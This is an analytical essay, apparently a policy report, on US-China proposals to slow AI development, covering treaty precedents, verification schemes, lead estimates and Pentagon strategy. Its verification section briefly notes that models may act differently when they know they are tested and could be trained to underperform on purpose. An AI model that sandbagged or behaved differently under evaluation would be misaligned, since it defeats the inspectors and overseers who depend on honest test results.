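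Michael's argument is a sound objection to the ceiling but not to the speed limit. In practice the difference might be less clear, because a follower can copy the leader's methods, and a treaty that restricted computing power or research would not necessarily stop that.

An American negotiator would prefer the speed limit, but China has the most reason to refuse the terms that most benefit the United States as the leader. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States needs a threat to bring China to a mutual agreement, which he calls "throttling". China's reason to refuse is a better argument against a treaty than the one Michael gave.

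### The test ban of 1963

The United States has signed a treaty of this kind from a position of strength. By 1963 it had about 28,000 nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's roughly 4,000, and it had carried out more tests. That August it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

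President John F. Kennedy's government expected the treaty to benefit the United States in two ways. Radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests reached people in every country, no matter who tested, so each side benefited when the other stopped. The treaty would also help the United States stay ahead, and Robert McNamara, who headed Michael's department as secretary of defense, argued in 1963 that the American lead was a reason to sign. He told senators that the treaty would push Soviet testing underground, where tests cost more and American scientists had more experience. He expected this to slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority.

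Some in the defense establishment disagreed. The Soviet Union was ahead in the largest bombs and had set off one of about 50 megatons in 1961. The physicist Edward Teller opposed a treaty that would stop the United States from catching up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, supported the treaty only with safeguards. They wanted a vigorous program of underground tests and the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly.

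They had good reason to insist on this. From 1958 the three nuclear powers observed an informal moratorium on testing, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had clearly prepared in advance. This is a strong example for an official who distrusts a voluntary slowdown in AI.

The treaty also restricted its members much less than an AI slowdown would. It limited where they could test, and both countries kept improving their weapons through underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. The precedent disproves the claim that a leader never gains from a treaty of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States would gain from an AI treaty.

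The history of the 1963 test ban treaty partly supports Michael's remark about fantasyland. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on the final text in less than two weeks, so a short meeting can produce a treaty. But formal talks had begun in 1958, and by 1963 both sides understood each other's positions and the science of detecting explosions. The United States and China had done no comparable groundwork on AI by September 2026, and nobody could have completed it during a state visit.

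Amodei wanted governments to attempt coordination "to the extent this is possible", not to reach a comprehensive deal in a single visit. In a CBS News interview that Shultz describes, Amodei thought the only treaty the two countries could probably sign was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Michael was right that a quick comprehensive treaty was unrealistic, and Amodei was nearly as pessimistic about one.

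### How anyone would check

The negotiators of 1963 first tried to ban all nuclear tests but failed, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Underground explosions can resemble small earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. The two sides then banned only the tests they could detect from outside with air samples, seismometers and, before long, satellites.

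Unlike a nuclear test, AI development produces no fallout that others could detect. Leicht and Singer say that the science of verifying it is "nascent" and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. In their account, industry would need to agree on what companies may do under a slowdown, then on how to check compliance, and the government would have to back the agreement so that no company could defect. Leicht suggests that a standard could limit the abilities of models, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Each limit would need a different kind of check.

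Embedded evaluators are the method closest to working. Leicht describes them as independent people with access to a company's internal models, logs, processes and communications. Anthropic's version gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish, according to Constantin. In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* that it can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them.

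Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish an alarming report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Karpf also thinks that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and he notes that Amodei, despite his concern, had not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares.

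The government's next step left that gap open. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord supported steps similar to the embedded evaluators. He proposed legislation that would require evaluators and set "speed limits" on self-improving AI, but still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

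Evaluators are much harder to use between countries. China would have to let foreigners read the internal messages of its leading AI companies, or the United States would have to trust evaluators whom Beijing had chosen. The same would apply in reverse, and the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors in a company that supplies it.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a primer for readers new to the subject, covers both unilateral verification methods, which one country can use alone, and bilateral ones, which need cooperation. Working alone, a country can use satellites to photograph large data centers and the power stations that serve them, and its intelligence agencies can follow shipments of chips. These methods would probably reveal a huge new site, but not what the computers inside were doing, because a building full of chips that answers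 customers' questions looks much like one that trains a new model.

With cooperation, inspectors could count the chips and keep track of them. One proposal has each chip answer a coded signal from a trusted computer nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometers away. A chip in the right place could still be doing forbidden work. The method also covers only chips built to answer, and China makes chips of its own.

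Inspectors could go further and check the computing itself. Training a model means making an enormous number of small adjustments to the numbers inside it. A developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals, and an inspector could pick some of those intervals at random, repeat the calculations and see whether the results match. If a developer had falsified one interval in twenty, a single check would miss the fraud 95% of the time, but sixty independent checks would all miss it only about 5% of the time (0.95^60). This method works well for training runs that a country has declared, but it can't find a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about. It would also require both countries to let someone handle their most valuable commercial secrets.

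The obvious way to enforce a limit on ability is to test finished models, but Coxon's "daily fact" is a serious problem for such tests. If models know when they are being tested, they may behave differently, and a developer that wanted to cheat could train a model to do badly on purpose. A company could also keep its best model in-house and submit a weaker one.

Amodei worries most about AI systems speeding up AI research, which is also the hardest thing to verify. Much of the resulting progress consists of better methods, and a method that makes training twice as efficient doesn't require a new building that satellites could photograph. A treaty that limited only chips would restrict AI development less each time someone found such a method. Inspectors would have to monitor the research itself, which again would require people inside the companies.

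These problems give Michael a stronger case than the one he made on television. A leading country that slows down under a treaty it can't verify may lose its lead to a rival that cheats, and in 2026 nobody could show that an AI treaty would be verifiable. But governments can work on these problems before they sign a treaty. The 1,386 employees had asked for this in July, and the United States could fund better verification methods without slowing any American company.

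## Cameron Stanley's "unilateral disarmament" argument

Cameron Stanley argued against calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported. Defense One published the story at 10 p.m. Washington time on Wednesday 23 September, the night before Xi was due in the city.

Stanley may have made the remark the day before, when he spoke at DefenseTalks, a conference run by the news site DefenseScoop. But Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that he discussed a shortage of computing power there, not a slowdown. Another official told the conference that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, while Graham's headline gives more than 2 million in one week, so the two reporters may have been covering different events.

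Spelled out, the reasoning behind the remark has four steps:

1. AI is a military capability.
2. China will not slow down.
3. If the United States slows down, power therefore shifts to China.
4. That shift would do more harm than the slowdown would prevent.

This numbering is not Stanley's, but he had defended parts of the case to a House subcommittee in May, before the debate about slowing AI development began.

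### Whether a slowdown would shift power to China

Stanley had good evidence that AI is a military capability. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) describes how US forces used his office's software in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It says that within weeks the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled them to strike more than 13,000 targets, and that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures come from the official who runs the software, and they measure speed and volume, not whether the strikes hit the right targets. But they do show that AI is part of how the United States fights. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven. Claude is made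 by Anthropic, one of the companies now asking for a slowdown.

The same testimony weakens the argument that slower development would amount to disarmament. Stanley told the subcommittee that the world's best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". He attributed Maven's success to engineers who sat with its future users and built tools around their decisions. He also wrote that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding". If that is the American advantage, the companies could train new models more slowly and the country would keep most of its lead.

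Stanley's complaint at DefenseTalks supports the same point. He said companies were putting AI into everything, and "that scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job because there was not enough computing power to run them all. Chips can't run existing models while they are training new ones, so Leicht's suggestion of limiting how much computing a company devotes to new models could ease the shortage. However, nothing guarantees that the Pentagon would get the spare chips.

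Stanley wrote that experts estimated the Chinese state had invested $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, against tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. This comparison overstates China's advantage, because most American AI spending is private. Elsewhere in the statement, he put private spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone.

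Heavy spending also doesn't show whether China would refuse a mutual limit. The United States was spending heavily on nuclear weapons when it signed the test ban. China had given no sign by September of wanting to slow down, so if Stanley meant that it would not go first, he had good reason to think so. That leaves open whether China would join in on acceptable terms. In November, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, pointed to a shared interest, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

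The Pentagon had already assumed there was a race in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on AI strategy that uses the phrase "in the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memo "treats the race as the weather" and never argues for it. Singh is right that a procurement instruction is an odd place to settle whether there is a race, though that doesn't mean there isn't one. An official whose orders assume a race has little reason to ask whether it could stop.

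How much power a slowdown would shift depends on its length and on the size of the American lead, which the next section covers. It also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can use distillation to copy from the publicly released models those systems are built on. Slower American releases would slow Chinese companies too, to the extent that they rely on distillation. Because these companies also do their own research, this would reduce the shift in power but not prevent it.

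### What disarmament meant in the nuclear age

Unilateral disarmament means giving up weapons without requiring a rival to do the same. The best-known argument about it took place in Britain, where the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, wanted the country to give up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. The Labour Party voted for the policy in 1960 and reversed itself a year later. It committed to a non-nuclear defense policy again for the 1983 election, which it lost heavily. In American politics, the phrase became mostly an accusation against almost any proposal for restraint.

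The most famous objection came from Aneurin Bevan, a hero of Labour's left, who shocked his followers in 1957 by saying that giving up the bomb would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". His point was that a country that disarms first has nothing left to trade. Stanley's remark makes most sense read this way, because Trump was about to meet Xi. An American promise to slow down, made the night before, would have given away something Trump might have exchanged for a Chinese promise.

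The United States has disarmed unilaterally before. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and he soon had the stockpile destroyed without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

This is a very strong example for Stanley's side of a rival exploiting restraint. Yet Nixon's decision did the United States little harm. The country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials doubted that germ weapons were of much use in battle. Some also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Giving up a weapon unilaterally can make sense if it adds little to a country's strength and endangers its owner. Pentagon officials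 think AI adds a great deal, so Nixon's decision is a poor model for AI policy. But it does show that calling a policy "unilateral disarmament" isn't enough to prove it's a mistake.

The comparison has a more basic flaw. Disarmament means giving up weapons a country already has, but the Pentagon would keep Maven and every model already on GenAI.mil if AI development slowed.

The nuclear freeze is a closer parallel. In the early 1980s a large American movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons while keeping the ones they had. President Ronald Reagan's administration opposed it, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages. That argument was about who was ahead, and the argument about AI should be too.

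Stanley's phrase is more defensible than this suggests, because military strength is relative. A radar that can spot every aircraft flying in 2026 may be useless against one built in 2030 to evade it. AI would probably become outdated fastest in cyber defense, since a new model may find software flaws that an older one missed. If China kept improving its AI for years while the United States did not, American systems would lose much of their value even if they stayed in use.

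So a long slowdown by one country could eventually amount to disarmament, but a short one would not. Amodei tried to avoid that outcome by proposing that American companies slow down only as far as their lead allowed.

### An illustrative race

The hardest part of Stanley's case to judge is whether losing ground to China would be worse than the danger of racing. The following small example illustrates the comparison using only invented numbers.

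Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to slow down. If only one races, it gains 4 points of advantage and the other loses 4. If both race or both slow down, neither gains on the other. Each country that races also adds *p* to the probability of a catastrophe in which each would lose 20 points.

If *p* is 5% and the United States races alone, each country's expected loss from catastrophe is 5% of 20, or 1 point. The United States ends up with 4 − 1 = 3, and China with −4 − 1 = −5. If both race, the risk is 10%, and each expects to lose 2 points.

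| Illustrative results at *p* = 5% | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | US 0, China 0 | US −5, China 3 |
| **United States races** | US 3, China −5 | US −2, China −2 |

Stanley is right that if China races, the United States does better by racing (−2) than by slowing down (−5). This holds even on a fairly alarming view of the danger. The total risk when both race is 10%, close to the figure Hubinger gave for the next decade, so a person could accept Hubinger's number and still refuse to slow down alone.

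But Stanley compared only the two outcomes in which China races. Both countries would be better off if both slowed down, and neither would lose anything. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side has a best choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off by making it than if they had cooperated. Stanley's objection to a unilateral slowdown is therefore no reason to reject a mutual one. If anything, the worse it is to slow down alone, the more a country needs an agreement before it can slow down at all.

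In the example, a treaty that relied on promises alone would not hold. Even if China slowed down, the United States would get 3 points by racing and 0 by slowing down too, and China could reason the same way. But suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the other country then returns to racing in time to cancel the advantage. Cheating is worth 3 points if it goes unnoticed and −2 if it doesn't, or 3 − 5*d* on average. That average falls below the 0 points for complying once *d* is above 60%, so verification would have to be good but not perfect.

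A country that races alone gains 4 points of advantage but loses 20*p* to the added risk, so racing stops being worthwhile when *p* passes 20%. The same threshold applies if the rival is already racing. At 25%, for example, a country facing a racing rival gets −10 by racing too and −9 by slowing down. Above 20%, therefore, each country should slow down whatever the other does, and Stanley's objection fails completely. If *p* is zero, the outcome when both countries race is no worse than when both slow down, so a treaty would bring no benefit.

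The threshold is the advantage divided by the harm of the catastrophe, and people who agree about AI may disagree about both numbers. Someone who thinks human extinction is 25 times as bad as falling behind China would set the harm at 100 against an advantage of 4, and the threshold would drop to 4%. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe might set the advantage at 16 and the harm at 20, and the threshold would rise to 80%. Some of the disagreement between the Pentagon and the researchers may be about how bad each outcome would be rather than what AI will do.

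Two changes to the example matter for the real dispute. The first is that the slowdown stays within the American lead, so the United States might lose half a point of its margin instead of 4 points. If the slowdown also removed the American share of the risk, the United States would get −1.5 by slowing down alone and −2 by racing, with China racing in both cases. If it removed only half of that share, the two choices would be equal. Amodei's plan is therefore defensible in the situation Stanley had in mind, if the lead is real and companies use the time to make their models much safer.

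The other change is to what the countries want. Suppose each one fears being dominated but sees little value in dominating, so that racing while the other slows down gains it only half a point. The added risk subtracts 1 point, so if China slows down, the United States does best to slow down too. Each country would race only because it expected the other to, and reassuring each that the other will slow down might be enough to stop them both.

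The Pentagon has not described its aims in those terms. Fortune (2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan on keeping American "global military preeminence", and a department official on guaranteeing American "dominance and security". A Chinese planner who read those words would expect the United States to race regardless of what China did.

### The Chinese ship

Faster military AI can also start the war it is meant to deter. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published five days before Stanley's remark appeared, described an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US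 nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air.

The report came from a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and the military discovered the error before anyone boarded the ship. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying.

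Later accounts differ on the role of a special operations analyst. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, says the analyst used a language model to produce the report. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) also says the analyst asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. The Jerusalem Post says the analyst used the chatbot but also credits the analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, so the same person may have made the mistake and caught it.

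Biddle complains that politicians and the press fixated on rogue AI and paid little attention to an error by an ordinary chatbot under human supervision. He has a point about the attention but goes too far in suggesting that the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding a ship is several steps away from nuclear war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it, and inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

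However, the *Yinhe* dispute lasted weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange the inspection. Stanley proudly told Congress that his office's systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A false report does more damage when forces can act on it before anyone has time to doubt it.

Officials argue more generally, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, that AI speeds up decisions such as which targets to strike, and that the United States must not fall behind if it may one day fight China. About the ship, the Pentagon would probably reply that people caught the error in time, and that analysts made serious mistakes long before they had chatbots, as in the *Yinhe* case. An official could add that better models would make fewer such mistakes, so slowing development would leave analysts with worse models for longer.

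That last argument is a good one, because the incident came from the hurried use of an existing model, and the company leaders were not asking the military to use AI more slowly. The incident is weak evidence for their proposal and much stronger evidence about the work of Stanley's own office. The claim that the safeguards worked is less convincing. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Catching one error also doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

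*p* should include the risk of an accidental war as well as the risk of losing control of AI. If racing to build and field better systems raised *p* from 5% to 7%, each country would still do best to race, but the result of both racing would fall from −2 to −2.8. The risk of escalation therefore makes an agreement with China more valuable, though it doesn't refute Stanley's objection to slowing down alone.

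Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). Humans were already involved in the decisions about the Chinese ship. One person asked the chatbot questions, and other people planned the boarding. But until almost the last moment, they had no reason to doubt what they had read.

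## How far the United States leads China in AI

Michael's point that a leader gains nothing from a treaty and Stanley's point about disarmament both depend on the United States being ahead. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that opponents of a slowdown, including some in the Trump administration, feared losing a lead of roughly six months. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The American lead in computing power is much larger. There is too little public evidence on military use to estimate the gap there.

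### Models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, has measured the gap between US and Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That put GLM-5.2 six months behind. In April, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

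Testers measure the lag in months by giving many models the same tasks, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Two models rarely score exactly the same, so testers have to decide what counts as a match. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways of doing it. If one American model scores 150 in January, the next scores 156 in May, and a Chinese model scores 153 in September, matching the Chinese model to the weaker American one gives a lag of eight months, and matching it to the stronger one gives four. The blogger prefers the third method, which draws a smooth line through the American scores. The line reaches 153 in March, which gives a lag of six months.

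This matters with real data too. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. It also found that the top score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Either progress sped up in 2026 or the two ways of measuring the lag disagree.

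The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The mathematics test is too easy to show a gap between the two models. Developers may also have trained their models on public test questions, by accident or on purpose. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on an uncontaminated test CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

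Small percentage gaps can therefore mislead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Elbaum cites a similar figure from Stanford University, 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023. Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers, so it is a decent measure of which chatbot people like, but a 3% gap on that scale could take a month or a year to close.

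Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, compared better with American models in a text ranking than in tests of cyberattack skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking at 40% lower cost, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code an attacker chose, and Kimi K3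 managed none. These tests were preliminary and covered only cyberattacks, where Kimi K3 may be unusually weak.

The gap in cyber skills has still narrowed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Epoch AI, which looked at a wider range of skills, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of four months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

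A lead of six months is a sensible middle estimate, though four and eight months are both plausible. All of these estimates compare released models, and a laboratory in either country may have a better one that it hasn't shown anyone.

### Computing power

The best recent comparison of computing power is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. Chips turn electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips filled the buildings.

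Horinger has an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90% range equivalent to 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much computing power.

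In August 2024, the largest site in the world had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, so by this measure it was two years behind. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger won't reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s until early 2028.

A single site doesn't show how much computing power China has in total, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may be as large or slightly larger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. The American figure is little more than twice the Chinese one, but both include data centers of every kind and don't measure how much computing the chips do with the power.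 Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so this doesn't give the ratio between the two countries either.

China is only about six months behind in models despite its shortage of chips, partly because Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models, and can rent chips abroad. A model's abilities also grow much more slowly than the computing used to train it, so a company with a tenth of the chips can make a model that is far more than a tenth as good.

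### Military use

American forces used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran. China has not fought a major war since 1979 and publishes nothing comparable to the Pentagon's figures on Maven.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese AI is three to 12 months behind American AI overall, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In the translation, the think tank also says that leading Chinese models can already help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that their energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment.

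The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* exaggerates when it says China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. An expert in the same Cipher Brief article makes a better point, that a three-month gap between models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at using them. Stanley made a similar point to Congress about the importance of adoption.

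The US government probably knows more than it publishes. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese models. One annex covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and another is classified.

### What moves the gap

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are the main reason China is short of computing power. Huawei has to use older manufacturing methods and lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

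Washington could give away much of this advantage by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips but better than Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Restricting these sales is therefore at least one way to protect the lead that doesn't depend on how fast American companies train models.

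Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers abroad. They may still fall further behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the lag could reach nine months because of the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

A developer can distill a model by sending the "teacher" many questions and training a "student" on its answers, without needing access to the teacher's inner workings. Elbaum's example is Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project that cost about $600. The researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then used them to train a small version of Meta's Llama model. The student learned to follow instructions much as the teacher did. The $600 covered only the last step, because Meta had already paid for Llama's basic training, which Elbaum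 puts at $82,000.

How much Chinese companies owe to distillation is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee, which wants tougher action against the practice, found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but "much" could mean a third or nearly all. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at cyberattacks. This is plausible because American companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks, which leaves fewer good answers to copy.

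The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so developers in both countries can build on them. They are also cheaper to use. UK AISI paid about $85 to run a long simulated cyberattack with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated that the same amount of work would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of having the best models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The United States could keep its six-month lead and still lose customers, and a slowdown would give them another reason to switch.

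### What outsiders can check

Critics of the race argument say outsiders can't verify who is winning, and for computing power they are largely right. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its chips without better information, and proposes requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

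The evidence on models is better, because anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers for this reason. Such tests can show which public model is better at a given task, and the results suggest that China's public models are very unlikely to be years behind American ones or already ahead of them. The tests can't show what a laboratory has not released, which military would fight better, or who will build superintelligence first. An estimate of how much a short pause would hurt the United States depends mostly on the lag between models, which is the part of the comparison outsiders know best.

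### The cost of a pause

If American companies stop improving their models and Chinese companies continue at full speed, the American lead shrinks by one month for each month of the pause. With a six-month lead, a three-month pause leaves three months, and a 12-month pause puts China six months ahead.

China also slows down if it relies on copying new American models. If a share *c* of its progress depends on them, the lead falls to *L* − (1 − *c*)*P*. Nobody has measured *c*, so the value of one-half in this table is only an illustration. Negative numbers mean that China is ahead.

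| Lead before the pause | After 3 months, China at full speed | After 3 months, *c* = ½ | After 12 months, China at full speed | After 12 months, *c* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2.5 | −8 | −2 |
| 6 months | 3 | 4.5 | −6 | 0 |
| 8 months | 5 | 6.5 | −4 | 2 |

The figures for *c* = ½ probably understate how much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing. Chinese developers could keep copying the American models that were already public until they had matched them. Starting six months behind, they might not slow down at all for the first six months. A three-month pause would then shrink the American lead by the full three months, and a 12-month pause would leave China three months ahead instead of level.

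On the other hand, Nvidia would keep making chips during a pause in training. American companies could restart with more computing power than before and might win back some of the lost time. How much that would help depends on how quickly AI was improving by then. If AI systems were doing most of the research, a country that came out of the pause a few months behind might find the gap very hard to close.

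Amodei proposed a slowdown rather than a pause, but a year at half speed loses as much time as a six-month pause. Stanley's warning applies to a year-long pause by the United States alone, which would probably erase the lead, but not to a three-month pause, which would leave the United States ahead on every line of the table.

Amodei would limit any slowdown by American companies alone to the length of their lead, but a lead of six or even eight months doesn't provide the extra year or two he hoped for.

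## The Pentagon's own AI programme and its dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, eight months before anyone asked Michael or Stanley about slowing down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy memorandum that committed the Pentagon to moving faster (Department of War, 2026). He wanted every part of the military to become an "AI-first" force, and he gave most of the work to Stanley's office and much of the supervision to Michael's.

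### The January strategy

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". The line about an "AI arms race" is only an instruction to build systems from parts that the military can replace as quickly as companies improve them.

His orders required Stanley's office to get the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made the ability to meet that schedule a main test in choosing suppliers. An official who refused Stanley's office access to data had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. Michael also had to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a budget review. Seven "pace-setting projects" required monthly progress reports, including one to develop AI agents for managing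 battles and another to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

Hegseth also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment". If he meant it in Coxon's sense, he considered the researchers' main worry a smaller risk than delay. But the passage is about how fast the department adopts new tools, so he may have meant agreement between offices.

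None of this depends on companies developing AI quickly. The 30 days start when a company releases a model, so Stanley's office could still meet the deadline if companies released half as many. In principle, the two men could have carried out nearly all of the January orders during a slowdown.

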